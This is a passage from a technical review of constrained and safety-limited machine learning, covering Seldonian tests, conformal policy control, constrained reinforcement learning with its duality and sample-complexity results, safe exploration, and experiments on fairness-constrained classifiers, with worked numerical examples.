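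Thomas and colleagues also mention a weaker requirement for small samples, under which the algorithm may return any model unless a third party could use the same data to show that it breaches the constraint. This reverses the burden of proof. With 1,000 held-out cases, the original test rejects a line with an estimated gap of zero, while the weaker one would accept an estimated gap of up to 0.22 (own arithmetic). They don't recommend the weaker requirement in general, and argue that a shortage of data doesn't oblige anyone to use a method without guarantees. I think that is right where the current system is tolerable, but the argument is much weaker where that system is the main source of the harm.

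The algorithm also returns No Solution Found without indicating why. There may be too little data, the candidate may have failed the test by chance, or the constraints may be impossible to meet together, as when the employer wants both similar mean predictions and similar mean errors. More data would help in the first two cases but not in the third. *Advanced Topics* lists explaining the result as an open problem.

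### Regulating a model that already exists

A safety test can only accept or reject a model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make an existing model safer by limiting how far its behaviour departs from that of a system already known to be acceptable. The method needs a *safe policy*, which must already meet the limit on expected harm, and an *optimised policy*, which has been trained for performance, possibly by somebody else. Where the optimised policy is more than β times as likely as the safe policy to take an action, the method cuts that action's probability to β times the safe policy's, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

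Suppose a model can give a cautious answer, which is harmful 1% of the time, or a bold answer, which is harmful 20% of the time. The safe policy gives the bold answer 10% of the time, and the optimised policy gives it 80% of the time. The user allows up to 10% of answers to be harmful (own example and arithmetic).

| Limit β | Share of bold answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less (safe policy) | 10% | 2.9% |
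| 1 | 33% | 7.3% |
| 1.8 | 47% | 10.0% |
| 8 or more (optimised policy) | 80% | 16.2% |

A safety test would reject the optimised policy outright. With β = 1.8, the developer can still get part of its benefit without retraining and stay at the limit. The software draws an answer from the optimised policy, keeps it if it is cautious, keeps it with probability 0.225 if it is bold, and otherwise draws again. This takes about 2.6 draws per answer on average, so meeting the limit requires extra computing time as well as giving up some of the policy's benefit.

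In practice nobody knows the harm rates, so the method must choose β from records of the safe policy's behaviour. It weights each record by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the recorded action. It starts from a small β, close to the safe policy, and raises it in steps. At each step it adds to the estimated harm an allowance for the next, unseen case, which it assumes to be as harmful as possible, and it stops before the total first exceeds the limit. In the example, the allowance is about half a percentage point with 1,000 records, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records, rather than to its square root (own arithmetic).

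Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where α is the user's limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced by another. The theorem assumes exact weights for the records. Computing these is impractical, so the working version approximates them.

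This guarantee limits the average harm over training samples and future cases, while a Seldonian guarantee limits how often the method returns a bad model, and neither implies the other. With a limit of 5% on harmful outcomes and a δ of 5%, a method that returns a harmless policy in 90% of runs and a policy that does harm half the time in the other 10% has an average harm rate of 5%. It meets the average guarantee but not the Seldonian one, because 10% of runs return a bad policy. A method that returns a policy with 5% harm in 95% of runs and one that always does harm in the rest meets the Seldonian guarantee, but its average harm rate is 9.75% (own arithmetic). For a developer who will deploy one model to millions of people, a limit on the chance of a bad model seems more reassuring than an average over hypothetical training samples. For many small deployments, the average may be more relevant.

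In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues used a small language model to propose sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were eventually invalid. Moderate control, which still permitted more than 60% invalid proposals, slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Since an invalid proposal wastes a trial but doesn't hurt anyone, the result is weak evidence of how much a strict limit on real harm would reduce performance.

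The method also depends on which actions the safe policy has taken. If that policy almost never gives a certain kind of answer, the records contain little evidence about such answers, and even a large β allows them only rarely. The developer must be able to compute how likely each policy is to take a given action, and the mix of situations must stay the same. Prinster and colleagues add that controlling risk on average doesn't show that a particular action is safe in a particular case.

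A developer who wants both kinds of protection could use part of the records to choose β and the rest to run a safety test on the resulting policy (own reasoning). The clipping would make the policy more likely to pass, and the test would bound the probability of deploying a policy that breaks the limit.

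## Constraints on sequences of decisions

In the hiring examples, the score of one applicant has no effect on the next. In reinforcement learning, a decision also changes what can happen afterwards. The standard model for this is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state, such as a robot's position, and the policy picks an action, which earns a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. A *constrained Markov decision process* also gives each action a cost, such as wear or the risk of hitting someone, and sets a budget for the total. The developer looks for the policy that

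maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and the budget d is the constraint level. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the average over chance events and any random choices the policy makes. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a busy corridor, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or a detour, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. Its budget is an average cost of 0.25 per trip. (All figures in this example are this report's own.) If the robot takes the shortcut with probability q, its average reward is 6 + 4q and its average cost is q. The best policy within the budget takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and earns an average reward of 7. For budgets between 0 and 1,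 the best average reward falls by 4 per unit reduction in the budget.

A fixed penalty k per unit of cost can't produce this policy. With the penalty, the shortcut is worth 10 − k and the detour is worth 6, so the robot always takes the shortcut if k is below 4 and never takes it if k is above 4. If k is exactly 4, the two routes are worth the same.

### Why there is no duality gap

For each multiplier λ, the highest attainable value of reward − λ(cost − 0.25) is again an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. In the example, this bound is the larger of 10 − 0.75λ (always taking the shortcut) and 6 + 0.25λ (always taking the detour). It is lowest at λ = 4, where it equals 7. The best feasible policy also has a reward of 7, so the duality gap is zero.

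Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for constrained Markov decision processes, as long as rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The result is not obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities. Suppose a robot is rewarded only if it goes through two risky doors in a row. A policy that enters each door with probability 1/2 is rewarded a quarter of the time. If the robot instead tosses one coin in advance to decide between entering both doors and entering neither, it is rewarded half the time (own example).

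The proof avoids the difficulty by representing each policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares. Any mixture of two policies' occupation measures is also the occupation measure of a single policy. In the example with the doors, that policy enters the first door half the time and always enters the second, because the robot reaches the second door only after going through the first. Mixing the occupation measures of the best policies for two budgets therefore gives a policy for any budget in between, with the corresponding mixture of their rewards. The best attainable reward is then a concave function of the budget, which, together with the room to spare, closes the gap.

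A neural network can only approximate an arbitrary policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total error of ε, the two policies' occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 100ε, so tasks with long horizons need a more accurate network to keep the difference small.

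### Why one fixed reward is not enough

Even when the duality gap is zero, finding the right multiplier and training on the single combined reward does not guarantee a policy that stays within the budget. In the shortcut example, the combined reward is 6 for both routes, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that always takes the shortcut and uses four times the budget.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with an agent that must monitor two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. Moving at random between the permitted options meets the requirement exactly. But if the developer gives the agent a reward of 1 per step at the base and a fixed weight per step in each region, no weights make this policy the only optimal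 one. With both weights below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base. If either is above 1, it stays forever in the region with the larger weight. With both equal to 1, every policy gets the same reward.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common. An unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained one often requires them. When it does, several policies must tie at the optimal multiplier.

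Their remedy is to treat the multiplier as part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every value of the multiplier, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After deployment, the multiplier keeps changing, rising when the agent exceeds the limit and falling when it stays below it. In the shortcut example with a step size of 1, λ rises by 0.75 after each shortcut and falls by 0.25 after each detour. Starting from zero, the robot takes the shortcut six times in a row and then settles into a cycle of one shortcut and three detours.

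The multiplier tracks total overspending, which in this case stays at around 4, so the average cost is about 0.29 after 100 trips and 0.254 after 1,000. With a step size of 0.1, the robot would overspend by 40 before its first detour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets the constraints with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. A smaller step therefore tightens the guarantee on reward but can prolong the early violations. The guarantees cover only the whole sequence of actions. If the developer stops the updates and deploys the current policy, the robot takes either the shortcut on every trip or the detour on every trip.

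### When the environment is uncertain

The mixing argument depends on the developer knowing, or being able to learn, how actions lead to new states. In *robust* constrained reinforcement learning, the developer knows only a range of possible environments and requires the policy to meet the constraint in all of them. The objective is the policy's lowest reward across these environments, and the environment that gives the lowest reward may not be the one where the constraint is hardest to meet. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the duality gap is positive.

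The example can be described as a robot that moves between a workplace and a charger. The robot earns 1 for each step at work. When it tries to go to the charger, it stays at work with probability p, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. From the charger it always returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5, and suppose the robot's discounted time at the charger must be at least 0.1. The arithmetic here and in the next paragraph is this report's own. The worst case for charging is p = 0.75, because the robot reaches the charger least often, and the worst case for reward is p = 0.25, because it leaves work most often.

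To meet the requirement, a policy that makes a fresh random choice at each step has to try for the charger 42% of the time, and it earns 1.727 in its worst case. The robot does better by tossing a weighted coin once, before it starts. With probability 0.45 it always tries for the charger, and otherwise it never does. This also meets the requirement and earns 1.755, which equals the best upper bound from the multiplier. If p were known, a step-by-step policy could reproduce the coin toss exactly by trying 37% of the time for p = 0.25 or 42% for p = 0.75. No single step-by-step policy reproduces it for both values, so the proof of zero duality gap fails.

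The gap here is less than 2% of the reward. (Ma and colleagues give a gap of 21/22, but for a required charging time of 1, which is impossible to meet because no policy can guarantee more than 0.22.) The example therefore shows that the theorem doesn't carry over, but not that the loss is typically large. Ma and colleagues report that other researchers have proved the gap is zero when the policy is drawn at random at the start, as in the coin toss. They also note that a primal-dual method may still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive.

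Their own method uses no multipliers. If the policy breaks a constraint in its worst case, the next update aims only to reduce that violation. Otherwise, the update aims to increase the reward, and the method records the best feasible policy so far. Their guarantee allows for an error that grows with the range of possible environments and can't be removed by more training.

### How training methods control the cost

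Most practical methods start from *policy gradients*. The developer runs the current policy, records rewards and costs, and estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect both totals. The simplest constrained version moves the parameters along the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient, and adjusts λ using the primal-dual rule described earlier.

This tends to oscillate. Suppose each update changes the robot's shortcut probability q by 0.05(4 − λ) and then changes λ by q − 0.25, starting from q = 0.45 and λ = 4. Then q swings between about 0.05 and 0.45, repeating every 28 updates, and never settles. When q has fallen back to 0.25, λ is at its peak, so q keeps falling. The average cost meets the budget, but the robot is over budget about half the time. Curvature in the reward or the cost would damp the swings, but in this example both are linear in q.

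Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the problem to λ being a running sum of past violations. Engineers call this integral control and usually combine it with a proportional term, which responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising. In the example, adding the proportional term 4(q − 0.25) to the weight on cost brings q to within about 0.01 of its target after 28 updates.

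The proportional term damps the swings much as the squared term in the augmented Lagrangian does, but without changing the quantity being optimised. The derivative term can act before the cost reaches the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it may make training unstable. The developer also has to tune the strengths of the three terms. None of this guarantees that every policy during training stays within the limit. The convergence proofs for multiplier methods assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

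Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and others introduced in 2017, tries to keep the policy within budget throughout training. Each update can choose only among policies close to the current one, a set called the *trust region*, because experience with the current policy is a poor guide to policies that behave very differently. Among the policies in that region whose estimated cost is within budget, the method looks for the one with the highest estimated reward. If the robot takes the shortcut 10% of the time and each update can change this by at most ten percentage points, it would move to 20% and then to 25%, where it reaches the budget.

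Stooke and colleagues write that the method uses a bound on how much the totals of two nearby policies can differ, and that it nearly satisfies the constraint at every update. It is more complicated than adjusting a multiplier because it needs an extra projection step and a slow search for a suitable step length.

### Averages, episodes and single decisions

So far the budget has limited only the average cost, not how the cost is spread across days. Suppose the robot makes four trips a day and has a budget of 1 per day. It could take one shortcut every day, or take four shortcuts on one day out of four and none on the others. Both patterns have the same average cost and reward. If a high-cost day means someone is injured, only the even pattern may be acceptable.

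The developer could instead require the cost of every *episode*, here a day, to stay within budget. An even stricter rule limits the cost of every decision, or forbids certain states. The table shows the best average reward per day in two cases. A shortcut costs 1 on average in both, but in the right-hand column the cost comes from occasional collisions.

| Limit | A shortcut always costs 1 | A shortcut costs 4 a quarter of the time, otherwise 0 |
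|---|---|---|
| Average daily cost at most 1 | 28 | 28 |
| Cost at most 1 on every day | 28 | 24 |
| Cost at most 0.25 on every trip | 24 | 24 |

Each row is stricter than the one above, so the best reward can't rise down the table. How much it falls depends on how random the cost is. When the cost is predictable, the daily limit doesn't lower the reward, because the robot takes exactly one shortcut a day. When a single collision would exceed the daily budget, the robot can never take the shortcut. The drop also depends on the length of the episode. If every trip were its own episode with a budget of 0.25, the limit would rule out the shortcut even at a fixed cost of 1, and the reward per trip would be 6 instead of 7.

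To meet the daily limit without giving up reward, the robot must base its choices on how much of the budget it has already used. If it takes the shortcut with probability 1/4 on each trip, regardless of earlier trips, it exceeds the budget on 26% of days. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the remaining budget to the state. The remaining budget starts at d and falls with each cost, with a rescaling for the discount factor. Once it drops below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward at each remaining step.

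The developer can then use almost any standard algorithm, because only the environment has changed. A single policy can also learn to handle many budgets. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier to the state instead, but Sootla and colleagues consider the remaining budget a more intuitive indicator of how close an episode is to breaking the limit.

The guarantee holds with probability one only if the penalty is infinite. In practice, somebody has to choose a large finite penalty. In the right-hand column of the table, a robot on its last trip of the day with its whole budget left gains 4 from a shortcut and has a one-in-four chance of overspending. If overspending lowers the total by less than 16, the best policy takes the shortcut. For rare and serious harms, this brings back the difficulty of choosing a penalty coefficient.

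Developers can enforce limits on single decisions more directly, with a filter that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any unsafe action before it is carried out. Ma and colleagues mention filters that correct individual commands, as well as *shields*, which developers derive from a formal specification of permitted behaviour. With a limit of 0.25 on every trip, a filter would replace each shortcut with the detour, however the developer had trained the policy.

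A filter has to check more than the next step, because an action can be harmless in itself but leave no safe way to continue, as when a car enters a bend too fast to brake in time. The filter therefore needs a model that predicts what each action leads to, and it is only as reliable as that model. Sootla and colleagues point out that many methods from control engineering assume partial knowledge of the environment and a safe policy to start from.

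### How much data a strict limit takes

When the developer has to learn the environment from data, meeting a strict limit also takes more data than meeting one that allows small violations. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) worked out how much more, assuming the developer has a simulator that can show the result of any action in any state. *Relaxed feasibility* allows the reward to fall short of the optimum by up to ε and the limit to be violated by up to ε. *Strict feasibility* allows the same shortfall in reward but no violation of the limit.

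With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of simulated steps needed is

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility, and SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility.

Here ζ is how far the safest policy stays inside the limit. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem without constraints. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the strict figure on the hardest problems.

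The figure for a strict limit is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². Total rewards and costs can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)ζ is the safest policy's margin within the limit, as a fraction of that maximum. A strict limit takes roughly 16 times as much data if this margin is 25%, and 400 times as much if it is 5% (own arithmetic).

A strict limit needs a safety margin large enough to cover the error in the algorithm's estimate of the environment. The margin lowers the reward by about its size times the multiplier, which can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss below ε, the margin must be smaller than ε by a factor equal to the multiplier, and shrinking the margin by that factor multiplies the data needed by the factor squared (own reasoning).

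Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers an agent that learns by acting in episodes, without a simulator that it can set to any state. If small violations are allowed, the constraint again adds nothing to the data needed. If none are allowed, it again adds a factor that grows with the inverse square of the room to spare. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same inverse square in its bound for tasks that never end. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives an upper bound that, when small violations are allowed, grows in proportion to the number of constraints, though that much data may not be necessary.

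### Learning without breaking the limit

These strict guarantees apply only to the final policy that the algorithm returns. Violations during training are harmless in a simulator, but a robot that learns in a real corridor may hit people while it finds out how risky the shortcut is. If it must stay safe throughout training, it can learn only from actions already known to be safe, and those may not provide the information it needs.

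*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) analyses a controller that must be safe in every environment that is still plausible. One example is a device with a limited capacity d₀ to absorb heat. The device is either worn or healthy, and the controller doesn't know which. In each round, the controller chooses a power level u and receives a reward of u. If the device is worn, this uses up θu² of its heat capacity, and a noisy sensor reads θu on average. If it is healthy, θ is zero and it can run at full power forever.

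Suppose θ = 0.1, the heat capacity d₀ is 10, full power is 1, the sensor noise has variance σ² = 1, and there are 10,000 rounds (this report's own numbers and arithmetic). On a worn device, the squared power levels may sum to at most 100, and the best safe policy runs at 0.1 throughout and earns 1,000. If the device were known to be healthy, the controller could earn 10,000. The controller needs evidence that the device isn't worn before it can safely exceed the worn device's limit, but that limit also restricts how much evidence it can gather, because the evidence depends on the same sum of squares. The total evidence is at most θd₀/(2σ²), or 0.5 *nats*, which corresponds to average odds of about 1.6 to one in favour of a healthy device.

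Running for longer doesn't help, because the available evidence doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If the chance of damaging a worn device must be no more than one in 100 million, the risk level Saligrama uses for this horizon, the controller can move beyond the careful policy on at most about 4% of healthy devices. On average, it therefore loses at least 8,600 of the 10,000. Its reading after the first risky action might show whether the device is worn, but by then a worn device would already be damaged.

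The result depends heavily on the permitted risk. If that risk were 5%, the same bound would allow the controller to move beyond the careful policy on up to 38% of healthy devices. A better sensor would also help. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1 would raise the available evidence to 50 nats, well above the roughly 18 needed at the stricter risk level.

Saligrama also gives conditions under which a safe controller can learn nearly everything it needs. It must have a safe experiment that it can repeat, that keeps producing information, and that returns the system to a state from which it can continue. His example is braking as hard as possible, which is safe and reveals how well the brakes work. The total reward lost in learning then grows at most in proportion to √(T log T) over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Before training a system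 under a strict limit in the real world, a developer could check whether its safe actions are informative in this way. If they aren't, a better sensor or a separate test under controlled conditions may help more than further training.

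## Experiments with classifiers and regression models

The theorems in the earlier sections apply to a known distribution or a large enough sample. With real data, a developer has to train models and measure how much performance falls. The measured drop depends on the dataset, the type of model, the definition of the requirement and the methods chosen for comparison.

### Predicting students' grades

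In the study of 43,303 Brazilian students described in the first section, Thomas and colleagues predicted grades from nine exam scores without using gender as an input. Grades ran from 0 to 4, and the gap in mean prediction error between women and men had to be at most 0.05, with about 95% confidence. They trained each model on all but one student, predicted that student's grades, and repeated this for every student.

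| Method | Size of the gap (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.27 |
| Penalty, coefficient 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Penalty, coefficient 1 | 0.04 |
| Seldonian algorithm | 0.03 |
| Seldonian algorithm with penalty 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Seldonian algorithm with penalty 1 | 0.01 |

All three standard methods predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men. More flexible models hardly reduced the gap, just as the best curve in the résumé example had almost the same gap as the best line.

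The Seldonian algorithms met the limit but had a slightly higher mean squared error, which Thomas and colleagues attribute to preventing the discrimination. This increase depends on leaving gender out of the inputs. If the university could use gender, adding a constant to the women's predictions and subtracting a constant from the men's would close the gap and also lower the squared error, by up to 0.02 (own arithmetic). Thomas and colleagues also warn that the smaller gap does not mean better predictions for every student. A group's mean error can be near zero even when the predictions for many of its members are far off.

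With a coefficient of 1, the penalty kept the measured gap below 0.05, but the error bars showed a chance of more than 5% that the limit was broken. With a coefficient of 0.1, it had almost no effect.

The Seldonian algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 repetitions, but any two of the training sets differed by only one student, so this is weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would be. The simulated résumé data give a better test of the guarantee, with 200 trials at each sample size. The strict version of the algorithm never returned a line with a gap above the permitted 0.1, and the approximate version did so in fewer than 5% of trials. Training with a penalty always returns a line, so with few applicants the gap often exceeded the limit, even when the penalty's coefficient gave a gap of about 0.1 on average.

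### Five definitions of fairness

For classification, Thomas and colleagues predicted whether each student's average would be at least 3.0, and imposed five definitions of fairness one at a time.

| Definition | What it compares between women and men | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the rates of positive predictions | At least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Difference in the rates of positive predictions | 0.15 |
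| Equal opportunity | Difference in the share of high performers the model misses | 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in the share of low performers the model rates as high | 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error | 0.35 |

For each training set size, they ran 250 trials, each on a new random sample of students, and tested the resulting classifier on a larger sample of the other students. They compared their algorithms with standard classifiers and two fairness methods. Fairlearn solves a series of ordinary classification problems in which the training examples have different weights. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between gender and the model's predictions, as a proxy for disparate impact.

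The Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and sample size. The standard classifiers typically broke it at every sample size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each broke it under some definitions. With small training sets, they often broke it even under the definitions they were designed for.

Some of these comparisons were uneven. The available Fairlearn code covered only demographic parity and equalized odds, so Thomas and colleagues substituted equalized odds for the other three definitions. Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact. The failures on small samples are more informative, but they are to be expected from methods that aim at a limit without a safety margin. Thomas and colleagues suggest using Fairlearn inside a Seldonian algorithm. If Fairlearn chose the candidate and the same safety test checked it, the comparison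 would show which search finds the more accurate models (own reasoning).

The article reports no significant loss of accuracy, but its supplement notes that accuracy was low in some cases and that in some the algorithms rarely returned a solution. The difference is mostly due to sample size. With enough data, the Seldonian classifiers were about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. The limits were also fairly loose. The first reductions in a disparity usually lower accuracy least, so a developer can't infer from a small loss at a 15-point limit how much accuracy would fall at a 2-point limit.

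### Gains that come from weak baselines

A new fairness method can look better than it is if researchers compare it with a weak alternative. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested how much of the reported progress remains under a fair comparison. Their baseline was *postprocessing*, in which the developer trains a model without any constraint and then chooses a separate acceptance threshold for each group. They required equalized odds and measured violations as the largest difference between any two groups in either the false positive rate or the false negative rate.

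They found two common mistakes in earlier comparisons. In one, researchers usually set the thresholds to make the groups exactly equal but allowed the new method to leave a gap. In the threshold example from the section on exact prices, closing the whole 12.5-point gap in acceptance rates lowers accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, while narrowing it to 5 points lowers accuracy by only 0.13. A new method that leaves a 5-point gap would therefore seem 0.22 points more accurate than the thresholds, even if it did exactly what thresholds set to leave the same gap would do (own arithmetic).

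Researchers also compared methods that start from different underlying models, so a new method may win only because its model is better. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt introduced *unprocessing*, which takes the scores from each fairness-constrained model and picks the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring the constraint. This shows how accurate the underlying scores are, so researchers can compare every method from the same starting point.

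The experiments covered 11,000 models trained on six data sets of up to 2.3 million people. The main experiments used American census surveys, with tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage for four racial groups. Each task had 1,000 models, from 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. The model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing was then adjusted, by changing its thresholds, to meet each level of the constraint. On held-out data, this single model matched or beat all the others at every level, within 95% confidence intervals.

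In three of the five main tasks, the winning model came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that such a method helps by producing more accurate scores, to which the thresholds are then applied. Some fairness methods even had higher test accuracy than the unconstrained models, possibly because their extra computation produced a better model. The slowest method took about ten times as long to train as the unconstrained model. Few studies would detect such an effect, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of methods that pursue both kinds of fairness, found only one that systematically analysed fairness, accuracy and computing cost together.

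The loss also depends on which groups the developer compares. In the income task, the most accurate model had a violation of 0.38 with four racial groups but 0.16 with the two largest. Exact equality can also be much harder to achieve than near equality. To equalise both error rates exactly, the developer may have to make some decisions at random in all but one group. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, allowing a difference of 0.05 made the randomness unnecessary.

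Cruz and Hardt advise training the best unconstrained model available and then adjusting the thresholds. This requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which is often infeasible, as Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) point out in *ABCFair*. Cruz and Hardt also tested only tabular data, where they think methods such as gradient boosting (which adds small decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) already give nearly the best possible scores. The results may differ for images and text.

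Each model shows, up to sampling error, that its combination of accuracy and fairness is attainable. But even 1,000 models per task don't establish the true Pareto frontier, because a better model could exist outside that set.

### Searching for the right penalty

Thresholds can't enforce every requirement. Developers have to impose a limit on a network's size during training, for example, and they often use a penalty to do it. Ramirez and colleagues measured how much searching it takes to find a suitable coefficient for the penalty. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and required it to keep at most 50% of its weights, with a penalty on the share kept. They tried a low and a high coefficient, then repeatedly tested the geometric mean of the two coefficients whose results fell on either side of the target. They stopped when the share came within one percentage point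 of 50%.

| Run | Coefficient | Weights kept | Accuracy on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

According to Ramirez and colleagues, a constrained method can solve the same problem in one run. Each constrained run took 1.6% longer than a penalised one, so a single constrained run would take a little over eight minutes, compared with about 57 minutes for the search (own arithmetic).

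The experiment is good evidence of how much effort it takes to hit a target, but it hardly measures a trade-off. Ramirez and colleagues say that keeping well under 50% of the weights lowers performance, yet the network that kept only a quarter was as accurate on the training data as the one that kept 84.5%. A developer who only needed to meet the limit could have stopped after the second run. The model from the seventh run, at 50.5%, is slightly over the limit. Accuracy on new digits might differ more between these networks, but the experiment reports only training accuracy.

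In the other experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, described in the first section, the requirement does conflict with accuracy, because the average predicted probability of one class must be at least 70% but only half of the 400 artificial data points belong to that class. A straight line can separate the two classes. Without the constraint, the classifier is 99.75% accurate and the average probability is 50%. Meeting the requirement with a Lagrange multiplier lowers accuracy by 15.5 points, to 84.25%.

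The multiplier method reached the target with every step size from about 0.002 to 100. It failed only with the five smallest step sizes, one of which was zero, because the multiplier grew too slowly or not at all. In the successful runs, the multiplier ended at about 1.83. The penalty sweep had tried 1 and 2.15 but nothing in between, which supports the concession that a finer sweep might have worked. As in the digits experiment, all the accuracies were measured on the training data, so neither experiment shows whether the requirement would hold for new cases.

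A toy problem with two inputs also can't show which constrained method works best on large networks. Because the field has no widely accepted method for constrained training, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, built harder tests from American census data. They used them to compare three recently proposed algorithms that nobody had implemented before.

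### Changing the trade-off after training

A penalty coefficient or constraint level normally has to be fixed before training. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, consider a company whose regulator tightens a fairness rule months after the company launches a system. Retraining a large model for each change would be expensive. Group thresholds are easy to change later, but Sakata and Fukuchi argue that these thresholds often give lower accuracy than a method that accounts for fairness during training.

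Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), trains the model so that changing the thresholds later works better. It enforces demographic parity between two groups. In the earlier example, the fairest thresholds, which make the acceptance rates exactly equal, were 0.556 and 0.444. If the company permits a larger gap, the thresholds move back towards 1/2, and decisions change first for the people closest to the fairest threshold. Changing these decisions helps accuracy most because, of all the people affected, these people have probabilities of success furthest from 1/2. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest if many people have scores close to that threshold.

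GFB uses this result by training two parts of the model together. One transforms the inputs, and the other turns the transformed inputs into scores. The scoring part minimises prediction error. The transforming part minimises a weighted sum of prediction error and the distance from the fairest threshold to the scores that lie between it and 1/2. After training, the company sets the permitted gap, and a quick search finds the matching thresholds.

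Sakata and Fukuchi tested GFB on two collections of face photographs (CelebA and UTKFace), census records (Adult) and criminal justice records (COMPAS). They compared it with four other methods. Two of these, FairBayes and YOTO, also allow the trade-off to be changed after training. FairBayes trains ordinary scores and then sets thresholds, while YOTO trains one network that takes the desired trade-off as an input. For GFB, FairBayes and YOTO, they trained one model and evaluated it at ten settings. The other two methods, EPO and FairBiNN, need a separate model for each setting.

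The table gives each method's *hypervolume*, the area of the accuracy-fairness plot that its results cover, measured from a point with low accuracy and a large gap. Higher is better, and each figure is an average over five runs.

| Data | GFB | FairBayes | YOTO | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| UTKFace | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
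| Adult | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

GFB beat both of the other adjustable methods on all four data sets, though FairBiNN did better on UTKFace and COMPAS. A method can have a high hypervolume despite bad results at some settings, so Sakata and Fukuchi also measured the area between the results and the ideal corner of high accuracy and no gap. GFB had the smallest area on every data set, but on Adult its lead over FairBayes was negligible (0.251 against 0.253). The COMPAS results varied so much between runs, with standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.13, that the order of the top methods is uncertain.

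Differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with Cruz and Hardt's finding that thresholds on an ordinary model worked as well as any other method. The two experiments used different definitions of fairness, and FairBayes didn't start from the best of 1,000 models. The type of data may matter too. GFB had its clearest advantage on CelebA's photographs, while its advantage on Adult's tabular data was small compared with the variation between runs. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of severe problems with how its data were collected.

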